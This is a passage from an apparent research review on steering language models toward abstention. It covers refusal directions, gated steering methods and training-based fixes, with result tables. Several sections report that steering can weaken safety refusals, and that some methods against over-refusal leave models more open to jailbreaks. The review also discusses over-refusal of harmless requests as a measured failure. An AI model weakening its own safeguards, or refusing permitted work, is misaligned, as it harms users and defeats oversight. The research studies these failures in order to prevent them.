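Steering along the recognition direction also changed behaviour, most clearly in Mistral 7B. Adding the direction made the model treat solvable problems as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model answer impossible problems that it had previously objected to. Both changes are harmful, so they show that the direction influences behaviour but not that steering along it would help. The steered models disputed the problem instead of refusing in stock phrases. Explicit refusals rose by no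 more than 5 percentage points in 47 of the 48 settings where Du and Hu could measure the change.

This is good evidence that a model can object to a question without using its safety direction. It is weaker evidence about confabulation, because a model can work out from the rules that a cotangent is undefined, but it can't work out from any rule that Wilson Brown doesn't exist.

### Evidence that they overlap

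Itai and colleagues found a somewhat larger overlap. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarity between their directions for invented names and for harmful requests was 0.19, and steering along either direction affected both behaviours.

In one example, they asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unmodified model didn't recall any such character. Subtracting the safety direction, which weakened safety refusals, made the model name an actress who doesn't exist. Itai and colleagues warn that an edit to reduce excessive abstention can also weaken safety behaviour. The direction for ambiguous questions was less of a concern, because its cosine with the safety direction was 0.09 and steering along it left safety refusals almost unchanged.

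Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four similar requests. One request concerns something invented or unverifiable, one is unsafe or invades someone's privacy, and each has a control that the model should answer. For example, the first might ask for a fictional character's phone number and the second for that of a neighbour. They computed two directions:

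d_K = (average over requests beyond the model's knowledge) − (average over their controls)

d_S = (average over unsafe requests) − (average over their controls)

The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike, both in three chat models and in versions of them that Son and colleagues had trained further. Adding either direction generally made the further-trained models refuse more of the control requests, with a large effect in Llama and a small one in Gemma.

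The directions differed mainly in the last layers. Their shared component favoured words like "sorry", and their difference separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different refusal directions gave similar trade-offs but different wording.

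The cosines probably overstate the overlap. Son and colleagues had a language model write the controls, and for both kinds of request they told it to prefer subjects such as public institutions and the user's own records. The two sets of controls are therefore alike, and subtracting them from the two refusal averages makes the differences similar. If both sets of controls had the same average activation C, and C and the two refusal averages K and S were all equally far apart, the three points would form an equilateral triangle. The angle between K − C and S − C would be 60 degrees, so the cosine would be 0.5 even if the model had no shared refusal signal. The measured cosines are above 0.5, but comparing them with zero is misleading.

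Like the unsafe requests, the requests beyond the model's knowledge come from sensitive areas such as personal data, fraud and malware. Asking for a fictional character's phone number, for example, somewhat resembles an invasion of privacy. This could explain why probes trained on unsafe requests correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases, while probes trained on knowledge cases correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the unsafe ones, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues instead interpret the asymmetry as a sign that safety refusals rely more on the shared part.

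They also trained each chat model on a dataset that teaches it to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. The table shows percentages before and after this training. The first three columns cover TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the last covers harmless requests that look harmful.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
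| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 → 48.5 | 19.8 → 19.2 | 17.2 → 32.3 | 26.4 → 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 → 39.5 | 30.3 → 20.6 | 24.5 → 40.0 | 35.3 → 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2 → 45.5 | 19.6 → 12.6 | 12.2 → 41.9 | 82.8 → 79.6 |

Safety training made all three models abstain more on trivia, which has nothing to do with safety. In Llama, nearly all of the additional abstentions came at the expense of right answers. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so the two behaviours moved in opposite directions. A single dial for all refusals can't produce that result, though a shared component alongside separate ones could. (Training changes many weights at once, so the side effect might also have nothing to do with a shared direction.)

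### How both findings can hold

The cosines are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things.

| | What the model should decline | Cosine with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions beyond its knowledge | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Du and Hu, 11 models | Impossible mathematics and code | 0.09 on average |
| Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Questions about invented names | 0.19 |
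| Son and colleagues, six models | Requests about invented or unverifiable things | 0.70 to 0.79 |

A direction's cosine can depend heavily on how researchers build the direction. When Du and Hu skipped the step that removes variation among solvable problems, the average cosine rose from 0.087 to 0.240, and the highest was 0.781, as high as those of Son and colleagues. About four fifths of the larger cosine came from the variation that the step would have removed, which probably includes topic and format.

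*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe for abstention in Qwen3-1.7B mainly detected a stock phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff, which opened nearly all its abstentions. The difference in means also contained information about the topic and how current it was. Two researchers studying abstention in the same model could therefore compare quite different vectors with the safety direction.

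A small cosine also leaves room for a sizeable side effect. If d_K and d_S have length 1, adding αd_K moves the activation along the safety direction by

α × cos(d_K, d_S)

At Itai and colleagues' main strength of 16, a cosine of 0.19 gives a shift of about 3, and even strengths that small had a noticeable effect in their tests. The comparison is rough because the two directions come from different layers, but it suggests that a cosine of 0.19 could be enough to disturb safety refusals.

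Steering along two different directions can raise refusals equally, even if the directions are exactly perpendicular. The effect of a small edit depends on its component along g, the gradient of the model's tendency to refuse. If g is at 45 degrees to both directions, small edits of the same size along either one raise that tendency equally.

When Aaliyan removed the safety direction, nearly all of the signal along the abstention direction remained, because the two directions are almost perpendicular. So abstention could continue even if the same later components use both signals. Removing the safety direction shows that abstention doesn't need it, but doesn't show that steering one behaviour leaves the other unchanged.

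### Truthfulness steering and harmful requests

The clearest evidence of harm to safety comes from steering toward truthful answers rather than toward abstention. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two existing methods, including ITI, on Llama 3 8B. Both improved the model's TruthfulQA results but also made it give unsafe answers to harmful requests more often.

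They found the same pattern with their own truthfulness direction, and most of the improvement in truthfulness came only at strengths that seriously damaged safety. Mild steering raised TruthfulQA accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests rose from under 1% to between 2% and 3%. Stronger steering raised accuracy by about 6 points and unsafe answers to between 28% and 41%. The strongest steering raised accuracy by 12 points and unsafe answers to between 67% and 75%.

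Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and safety refusals. A general increase in answering could also explain part of it. In Torop and colleagues' tests, ITI made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to answer, which is a safety failure when the request is harmful. Steering toward abstention makes a model answer less, so its more likely side effect is that the model refuses harmless requests, as in Joad and colleagues' experiments.

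Mahmoud and colleagues propose a remedy for further training, but they did not test it on steering. They use a sparse autoencoder to separate features for refusal from features for hallucination, then block the part of each training update that would change the refusal features. When they trained Llama 3 8B on harmless common-sense questions, ordinary training raised the rate of unsafe answers to between 9% and 10%. With the remedy, the rates were 0.6% and zero, about the same as before training, and the model still improved on common-sense benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favours the remedy because it also used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary training did not.

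A steering vector d could get similar protection by losing its component along the safety direction r, where r has length 1:

d_new = d − (d·r)r

At a cosine of 0.19, d_new keeps 98% of the original vector's length, so the subtraction would barely weaken the steering, but at 0.75 it keeps only 66%. The subtraction prevents a direct push along r in the edited layer, though d_new could still affect refusals in later layers.

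In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five methods, including one based on a similar idea, on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods were meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that look harmful, which is a different problem from false abstention. Most of them succeeded, and the models still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before. But the models became more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), which a test of only plainly harmful requests would have missed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe responses to jailbreaks fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%, depending on the method. The method that removes overlap with the safety direction did not prevent this, and its share of safe responses fell by 9 to 25 percentage points across the four models.

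Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. They didn't test safety refusals in this experiment, but they found a similar weakness. The steered models followed the supplied text more often, and their accuracy on questions without supplied text hardly changed. However, when the text was on the right topic but irrelevant to the question, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%, because the model relied on the irrelevant text too.

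## Steering only when the model seems not to know

An edit that pushes every question equally mostly moves the threshold for abstaining, so it loses good answers along with bad ones. Gated steering tries to avoid this by editing the activations only when the model seems to lack the answer. It has three steps:

1. Read a signal of missing knowledge, such as a probe's score.
2. Compare the signal with a threshold.
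3. Add the steering vector if the signal is above the threshold, and otherwise leave the activations alone.

As a formula, this is

x_new = x + gαd

where the gate g is 1 when the signal crosses the threshold and 0 otherwise. Some methods use a soft gate, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The signal and the vector d can come from different directions.

### What the gate's errors cost

Suppose that the gate opens on 80% of the questions where the model would otherwise make up an answer. This is its hit rate. It also opens on 10% of the answerable questions that the model would otherwise answer, which is its false alarm rate. Whenever the gate opens, the edit turns the answer into an abstention 90% of the time. If all these events are independent, then

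made-up answers prevented = 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

good answers lost = 0.10 × 0.90 = 9%

A perfect edit would raise these figures to 80% and 10%, so no edit behind this gate can prevent more than 80% of the made-up answers. A stronger edit doesn't improve the ratio between the two figures, because that ratio depends only on the gate.

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 900 of them answerable, the unsteered model made up about 27 answers and answered about 668 answerable questions. This gated edit would prevent about 20 of the made-up answers but lose 60 of the answers to answerable questions. That is much better than the equal shift of −0.5, which prevented 14 and lost 164, but it still loses three answers to answerable questions for each made-up answer it prevents. To lose only as many as it prevents on this mix of questions, the gate would need a false alarm rate of about 3%.

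Real gates and edits probably aren't independent. When the model is uncertain about a question, the gate is more likely to trigger and the answer is easier to change. If so, the edit succeeds more often on questions that trigger the gate, and the two figures rise toward 80% and 10%.

### Gated and ungated steering on the same questions

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the same steering edit with and without a gate. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 4,000 short factual questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Each model gave one main answer to every question and five more by random sampling. A wrong main answer counted as an uncertain error if none of the six answers was right and at most two of the samples repeated it. It counted as a confident error if at least four samples repeated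 it.

The steering vector was the average activation on questions with no right answer among the six minus the average on questions with at least one. The gate was a probe that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Sadeghi and Becker set its threshold so that about a tenth of the questions the model answered correctly would trip it. They also tried a simpler gate, based on the entropy of the first answer token:

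H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. H is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and computing it requires no access to the activations.

Each cell of the table gives two increases in abstention, in percentage points. The first is for uncertain errors, and the second is for questions the model had answered correctly. The last column shows a weaker ungated edit that loses as many right answers as the probe's gate does.

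| | Ungated | Probe as gate | Entropy as gate | Weaker ungated edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 / 7.5 | 28.9 / 2.5 | 40.0 / 3.4 | 24.9 / 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30.1 / 3.0 | 25.2 / 0.8 | 22.8 / 1.3 | 12.2 / 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3 / 0.8 | 17.4 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 0.6 | 15.0 / 0.6 |

In Llama, the ungated edit turned about 80 uncertain errors into abstentions and lost 63 right answers. With the probe as a gate, it turned 52 into abstentions and lost 21 right answers. The last column gives a fairer comparison, since steering less would also lose fewer right answers. By that measure, the probe's gate helped a lot in Qwen but only a little in Llama. In Gemma, the ungated edit lost only five of 644 right answers, so a gate could prevent very few losses.

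The gate and the edit are also not independent. If they were, a gate that opens on a tenth of the right answers would leave about a tenth of the losses, but about a third remained in Llama and Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a gate should keep at least 80% of steering's reduction in confabulation and at most half of its increase in over-refusal. The probe met this standard only in Qwen, and entropy met it only in Llama. Gating on internal activations was therefore not clearly better than gating on the output.

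Neither gate could do much about confident errors, the kind users are least likely to notice, because the edit itself hardly changed them. Even without a gate, abstention on these questions rose by only 2 to 5 points. Gemma made 576 confident errors and 328 uncertain ones, so steering removed only about 8% of the two groups combined.

The experiment reports both sides of the trade-off as changes from the unsteered model. That baseline was unusual because the prompt included an example of answering "I don't know", and the models already abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions. The model also already abstained on most of the questions used to compute the "no right answer" average, so the vector and the probe may work less well on the remaining errors.

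### Checking the answer as the model writes it

A gate that reads only the question has to predict an error before it happens. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, instead check the answer while the model is writing it. They call the method flexible activation steering with backtracking, or FASB. It uses probes on the 24 attention heads that best separate true answers from false ones:

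1. The model writes normally. After each token, average the probes' estimates to get p, the probability that the answer is going wrong.
2. If p is above a threshold β, delete the last 10 tokens.
3. Rewrite them and continue to the end of the answer, adding a steering vector to the chosen heads at every token.

The steering strength is

r = αp if p > β, and 0 otherwise

With their settings for Llama-2-7B-Chat, β = 0.4 and α = 60, an estimate of 0.6 gives a strength of 36, and an estimate of 0.35 gives no steering. The strength stays fixed after the alarm, and the model backtracks at most once per answer.

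The table shows percentages on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions. The last column is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers. A dash means the paper gives only this product.

| | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 |
| ITI, which steers every answer | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| FASB | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| FASB, deciding from the question alone | – | – | 72.6 |
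| FASB without backtracking | – | – | 62.1 |
| FASB with a threshold of 0 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 78.2 |

Much of FASB's gain in truthfulness remains after allowing for uninformative answers. Even if every uninformative answer was true, at least 79.7% of FASB's answers were both true and informative, compared with at most 66.8% of the unsteered model's.

Backtracking mattered most. Without it, the product fell below that of the unsteered model, presumably because the model had already written the false claim by the time it was detected. Reading only the question also worked less well than reading the answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it is much harder to tell from a question alone whether the reply will be true than whether the request is harmful.

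Choosing when to steer made only a small difference. Steering every answer, by setting the threshold to 0, scored only 2.4 points lower than steering selectively. At a threshold of 0.4, the gate triggered steering on 407 questions, which is almost all of them if, as seems likely, the count covers one half of the benchmark. The gate also did little to limit the harm from strong steering. When Cheng and colleagues raised α from 60 to 100, 97.8% of answers were true but only 18.5% were informative.

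Part of the drop in informative answers may come from some difference in the set-up that is unrelated to steering. At a threshold of 0.9, steering should rarely be triggered, and the multiple-choice scores do return almost to their unsteered values. Yet only 84% of the open-ended answers were informative, compared with 99.5% for the unsteered model.

The added delay is modest, though the paper measures it in tokens, not seconds. An alarm adds 10 tokens, which is a fifth more work for a 50-token answer. A chatbot that displays text as it writes would also have to hold back the latest 10 tokens, or users would see words disappear. Cheng and colleagues also tried waiting for the complete answer and rewriting all of it if necessary. This scored slightly higher, 82.0, but roughly doubled the work for answers that needed rewriting.

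The paper reports neither the false answer rate nor the false abstention rate. It doesn't sort the questions by whether the model could answer them, so an uninformative reply could be a correct abstention or a failure to answer a question the model could have answered.

### Choosing how hard to push

FASB still needs someone to pick α. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, derive the strength from the signal itself. Their method, called MERA, trains a linear probe w so that w·x predicts the model's error on a question, and then looks for the smallest edit v that brings the prediction down to a threshold τ:

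minimise ‖v‖² subject to w·(x + v) ≤ τ

Any part of v perpendicular to w would make the edit longer without changing the prediction, so the best edit lies along w:

v = ((τ − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w if w·x > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose τ is 0.4. An activation with a predicted error of 0.7 gets an edit that lowers the prediction by 0.3, one at 0.5 gets an edit a third as large, and one at 0.35 gets none. (The paper also writes the strength as the larger of 0 and (τ − w·x)/‖w‖². This has the sign the wrong way round, and would edit exactly the activations that MERA is supposed to leave alone.)

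The edit lowers the predicted error by construction, but the model may not make fewer errors. As with ITI, the probe's weights may be a poor direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared truthfulness directions while keeping the disturbance to unrelated text equal, and the best probe shifted the preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did.

MERA therefore includes a test on labelled examples that played no part in training the probe. Hedström and colleagues try K values of τ on N such examples and accept a value only if the measured improvement exceeds

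ε + √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

where ε is the smallest improvement worth having and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. They set ε to 0 and δ to 0.01. With 10 candidate values and 1,000 examples, accuracy would have to rise by more than 6.2 percentage points. With 250 examples, it would have to rise by more than 12.3. If no value passes, MERA doesn't steer at all on that task. The paper calls this "abstention", but it means leaving the activations alone, and has nothing to do with the model replying "I don't know".

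Hedström and colleagues report that MERA reduced errors without making performance worse across several model families and tasks, and that it did better than existing methods. They tested it on tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as multiple-choice questions, where the aim is to replace a wrong label with the right one, so the results include neither a false answer rate nor a false abstention rate. MERA's guarantee concerns average performance on data like the calibration set, so an edit that corrects 40 wrong answers but makes 20 correct ones wrong could satisfy the guarantee.

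The test would still be useful for steering toward abstention, since it works with any measure of performance. A developer could use a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with a wider safety margin because such scores vary more. An edit that lost too many right answers would then fail the test, and the model would run without the edit.

### What the gate has learned to recognise

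Weng and colleagues treat when to steer and how to steer as separate problems in FineSteer. Their mixture of prototype vectors determines how. To decide when, they collect activations on prompts that need steering, find the mean μ and the main directions V along which these activations vary, and compute for a new activation h

s = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

The score s is the share of the squared distance from the mean that lies along those directions. A high s suggests that the prompt is the kind that needs steering. The main experiments also used ordinary prompts to train a function that converts s into a soft gate.

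With FineSteer, the share of true answers on TruthfulQA rose from 45.5% to 62.4% in Llama 3 8B and from 48.4% to 54.3% in Qwen2.5 7B. (The 7.6% improvement that the paper advertises for Llama 3 is its lead over TruthFlow, in percentage points.)

The results for preserving the models' abilities look even better. Steering cut Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K's math problems from 97% to 34% without the gate, but only to 95% with it. Unsteered, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 92.8% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 90.6% with gated steering and 66.4% when TruthFlow steered it on every prompt.

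However, Weng and colleagues measured whether a model keeps its abilities when steered to refuse jailbreaks, not when steered against hallucination. Their gate had to distinguish jailbreaks from math problems and from harmless requests that look harmful. Gating against confabulation is probably harder, because a question about a real basketball player and one about Wilson Brown can differ only in the name.

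The hallucination experiment hardly tests this ability. The gate was meant to recognise questions like those in TruthfulQA, and all the test questions were of that kind. Removing the gate raised Qwen's share of true answers only from 54.3% to 54.8%, as one would expect if the gate was open nearly all the time. Weng and colleagues report neither error rate for this task. They also don't report how many answers were informative, so some of the gain could come from empty replies.

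### Different reasons for having no answer

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on unanswerable questions, mainly in LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They wrote multiple-choice questions that included "Unanswerable" as an option, and made some of them impossible to answer by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right answer from the options.

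They then compared SAE latents on unanswerable questions where the model had abstained with latents on answerable questions it got right. The edit adds the directions of three latents associated with abstention and subtracts the directions of three associated with answering. It applies only to the prompt, before the model writes its answer.

The gate is soft:

g = σ((u − τ)/T)

Here u is the average activity of the abstention latents at the last prompt token. Hasanov and colleagues set τ halfway between the typical values of u for abstentions and for answers, and T to a quarter of the distance between them. This makes g equal to σ(2), or 0.88, for a typical abstention and σ(−2), or 0.12, for a typical answer, so answerable questions are still steered slightly.

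Because this gate reads the same kind of latents that the edit amplifies, it steers most strongly when the model is already inclined to abstain. It steers only weakly when a question doesn't activate those latents, even if the model is about to make up an answer.

The results below are percentages on UNK-VQA, a benchmark that alters questions so that they can't be answered from the image. The harmonic mean of two rates a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either rate is low.

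| | Right, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |
| Constant added to the abstention option | 29.4 | 53.8 | 38.0 |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |

The false answer rate fell from 66.8% to 49.7%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 6 points. The constant in the third row, which raises the score of "Unanswerable" by 2, did almost as well. That constant was the best in a later sweep, while the paper's main comparison uses a smaller one that scored 36.3. The modest gap suggests that most of the improvement came from moving the threshold. The paper's tests of individual components don't include the same edit without a gate, so the gate's contribution is unclear.

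Another benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. A pair counts only if the model answers the answerable question correctly and abstains on the unanswerable one, so an edit that makes a model abstain on everything would score zero. The last column shows the score of the best of six methods that withhold an answer when some measure of the model's confidence is low.

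| Why the question has no answer | No edit | Dr. No | Best confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is missing | 24.6 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |

Dr. No improved on the unsteered model in all three rows but beat the confidence thresholds only when the question didn't fit the image. It did worst when the right option was missing. Hasanov and colleagues argue that such a question still makes sense and has an answer, so the model has to check every option before it can tell that something is wrong. A lack of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since they built 5,000 questions of this type to find the latents. But they kept only those on which the model abstained, which may have removed many of the hard cases.

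Hasanov and colleagues also steered Qwen3.5 2B on text, with latents from synthetic math problems. On three sets of math questions from AbstentionBench, the average false answer rate fell from 29.0% to 11.8%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. This is one of the better trade-offs reported for steering toward abstention.

The paper reports results for both answerable and unanswerable questions, which few papers on gated steering do. But accuracy on answerable questions doesn't fully measure false abstentions. If the edit turns a wrong answer to an answerable question into an abstention, accuracy stays the same while false abstentions rise, so the rise could be larger than 2 points. The method added only 1% to the running time in a small test on the image model.

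The improvement didn't carry over to MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several documents and a needed fact may be missing. The harmonic mean there fell from 61.1% to 59.9%. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the latents at the end of the prompt reflect problems visible in the question, while a missing fact in MuSiQue becomes apparent only once the model tries to connect the others. If so, a gate that reads its signal at the end of the prompt reads it too early, and checking during the answer, as FASB does, might work better.

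## Reading the signal instead of pushing it: classifiers, prompts and training

Every gated method contains a detector that estimates whether the model lacks the answer. The simplest way to use the detector is to leave the activations unchanged and show "I don't know" whenever it flags a question. All other answers are exactly what the unedited model would have written, so this approach can't garble text or turn a right answer into a wrong one, though it can withhold right answers.

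### A classifier that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues built a detector from the commit-abstain circuit, the small set of heads and MLPs they had found by training gates. The detector takes as input the contributions vₖ that 16 to 64 of these components make to the commit-abstain margin Δ at the last token of the prompt, along with summaries such as their mean and extremes. A small neural network uses these inputs to estimate the probability that the question is answerable. If the probability falls below a threshold, which the researchers set on separate validation questions, the decision is to abstain. The detector runs before the model writes its first token.

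Across ten models and three datasets, the classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, which closely tracks what the model does by itself. The false abstention rate fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The false answer rates in the table are calculated from the accuracies and the false abstention rates, which is possible because half the questions in each set are answerable.

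| | False answer rate | False abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions with no known answer | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |
| Average | 30% → 25% | 32% → 13% |

Most of the average gain comes from fewer false abstentions, and the results differ a lot between datasets. On MuSiQue, the models had abstained on almost half of the answerable questions. The classifier corrected many of these abstentions but more than doubled the false answer rate.

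Both rates fell sharply only on the open questions, which may be an easy case. The unanswerable questions in that set ask about unsolved problems and future events, so a classifier could do well just by recognising that kind of question. The false answer rate hardly moved on SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable.

### Why a classifier can reduce both errors

Unlike an equal push, a classifier can change the order of the questions, because it doesn't have to give every component equal weight. In its simplest form it computes

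score = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

The margin is the special case in which every weight w is 1. Suppose two components contribute 2 and 1 on an answerable question, and 8 and −4 on an unanswerable one. The margins are 3 and 4, so any push strong enough to stop the false answer also stops the good one. With weights of 1 and 3, the scores become 5 and −4, and a threshold of zero classifies both questions correctly.

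Similarly, on the research question about multiple sclerosis, a single MLP in Llama 3.2 3B outweighed several components that pushed toward abstention. The classifier estimated a 9% chance that the question was answerable. In another case, Ministral 3B was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and was asked whose key figures had returned to parliament. The margin was 1.4, so the model answered, but the circuit's own contributions added up to −5.2, and the classifier's estimate was 17%.

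Reweighting seems to account for most of the gain. Logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum, improved accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the neural network. The choice of components also matters. The same kind of network trained on random components outside the circuit scored 69.4%, about the same as the margin. The information can also be found elsewhere. HaMI, an existing detector that reads the full activations at selected tokens of a written answer, reached 79.2%. The circuit classifier's practical advantage over HaMI is that it works before the model writes anything.

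The classifier's average error rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.83, whereas tripling the outputs of either group of components barely moved d′ from its unedited value of 1.00. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, raising its threshold until it abstains on 32% of answerable questions, as the unedited models do, would give a false answer rate of about 9%, compared with 30% for those models.

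On the earlier mix of 900 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, the classifier, at its average rates, would prevent about 5 made-up answers and restore about 174 answers that the model had withheld. But the classifier only judges whether a question is answerable. Restoring an answer also requires a way to make the model respond when it is about to abstain, and the experiment doesn't show how often those responses would be right. A developer who uses the classifier only to block answers can't reduce false abstentions.

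Nguyen and colleagues also applied their classifiers to two new datasets without retraining them. Average accuracy rose from 87.0% to 91.6% on HotpotQA and from 67.0% to 76.1% on SelfAware. These averages include two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, for which the team located new circuits and trained new classifiers on the original three datasets. Accuracy improved in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. However, invented names would have been a harder test, because the new datasets contain familiar kinds of problems. HotpotQA, like MuSiQue, leaves out documents that the model needs, and SelfAware includes questions with no definite answer.

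The best signal to read probably depends on why the answer is missing. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, chose correctly only 55% of the time here. It can miss an unsupported answer that the model repeats all ten times. Roy and colleagues found, however, that the model's output confidence detected wrong answers to trivia questions better than probes on its activations did.

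### Storing the push in the weights

Training offers a way to make steering permanent and selective at once. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, developed a method called CASAL (contrastive activation steering for amortized learning), which uses steered activations as training targets for part of one layer:

1. Ask the model each question ten times. The question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. Discard the rest.
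2. At one layer, record the activation a at the last token of each question. Compute v, the average over unknown questions minus the average over known ones.
3. Give each unknown question the target a + αv and each known question the target a − αv.
4. Train part of the layer to bring its output as close as possible to the targets, measured by squared distance. Then put the new weights back into the model.

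Ordinary steering toward abstention pushes every question the same way, while CASAL pushes known and unknown questions in opposite directions. The labels set the direction during training. Afterwards the layer has only its input to go on. Let p be the probability that a question is unknown, given that input and equal numbers of both kinds. If the trained part is flexible enough, the output with the smallest expected error is

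a + α(2p − 1)v

A question with p = 0.9 gets 80% of the full push toward abstention, one with p = 0.5 gets no push, and one with p = 0.1 gets 80% of the full push toward answering. In effect, CASAL stores a soft gate and a steering vector together in the weights. Like any gate, it will make mistakes when the layer's input doesn't indicate whether the model can answer correctly.

The table shows percentages before and after training. In the first three rows, the test questions come from a different source or group than the training questions. The last two rows are for a model that answers questions about images.

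| | False answers, unknown questions | Refusals, known questions | Accuracy, known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from Wikipedia to web questions | 50.7 → 32.4 | 7.9 → 11.7 | 95.8 → 90.1 |
| PopQA, from one group to another | 74.4 → 23.4 | 18.2 → 19.1 | 91.1 → 84.3 |
| From TriviaQA to EntityQA | 50.7 → 11.7 | 12.9 → 13.8 | 95.8 → 95.8 |
| Photos of dishes | 72.4 → 33.3 | 13.9 → 25.4 | 76.7 → 90.4 |
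| Photos of landmarks | 75.8 → 31.3 | 3.6 → 3.1 | 90.8 → 99.0 |

Yang and colleagues report that hallucination fell by about 30% to 40%, which seems to mean percentage points. The drops in the table range from 18 to 51 points. Refusals of known questions rose slightly in most rows but nearly doubled for photos of dishes, where ordinary fine-tuning had much the same effect.

Accuracy on TriviaQA and PopQA fell by more than refusals rose, so CASAL may have turned some right answers into wrong ones. It's hard to be certain, because the untrained model's refusal rate and accuracy on PopQA add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same replies.

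The size of CASAL's improvement on EntityQA is uncertain because a copying error in the starting values seems likely. The starting false answer rate and accuracy match those in the TriviaQA row to the second decimal, and elsewhere the paper gives a starting accuracy of 88.6% for EntityQA. This would otherwise be the most impressive result, since EntityQA contains the players, films, cities and songs from Ferrando and colleagues' work. The results after training are still informative. CASAL's false answer rate was 11.7%, compared with 12.8% to 23.1% for three standard kinds of fine-tuning, and it refused fewer known questions than any of them.

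CASAL also needs little training data and computation. With 640 training questions, it matched or beat the standard methods trained on 12,800. It used less than a thirtieth as much computation per token as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning of layer 16 in a 32-layer model runs all 32 layers to get an output, then traces the error back through 16 of them. CASAL's targets are set at the layer itself, so training involves only that layer. The comparison leaves out the 6,400 answers needed to label the 640 questions, though the other methods need such labels too.

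General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on GSM8K's math problems fell from 77.5% to 77.0%, a far smaller loss than O'Brien and colleagues saw when they steered models toward refusal. Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with contrastive activation addition, which reduced false answers about as much but did more damage on known questions, where accuracy fell from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30. Few people would steer so late in the network, so this exaggerates the difference, but a vector that pushes known questions toward abstention should still do worse than training that pushes them away from it.

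Some of the trained model's abstentions contain new confabulations. Yang and colleagues printed ten replies from Llama 3.1 8B to a question about the religion of a Father Jean Bernard. In all ten, the model stated that it lacked information or couldn't verify it. In four, it then named other priests with similar names, who were different each time and probably made up. Counting these replies simply as abstentions leaves out the possible confabulations. Yang and colleagues tested only short factual answers and have not yet tested reasoning models systematically.

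### Asking the model to abstain

A developer can also tell the model to abstain when it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested such an instruction on 50 questions. Ten had the answer in the prompt. The other 40 came with no useful text, contradictory sources, text on the right topic that lacked the answer, or a demand for a confident reply.

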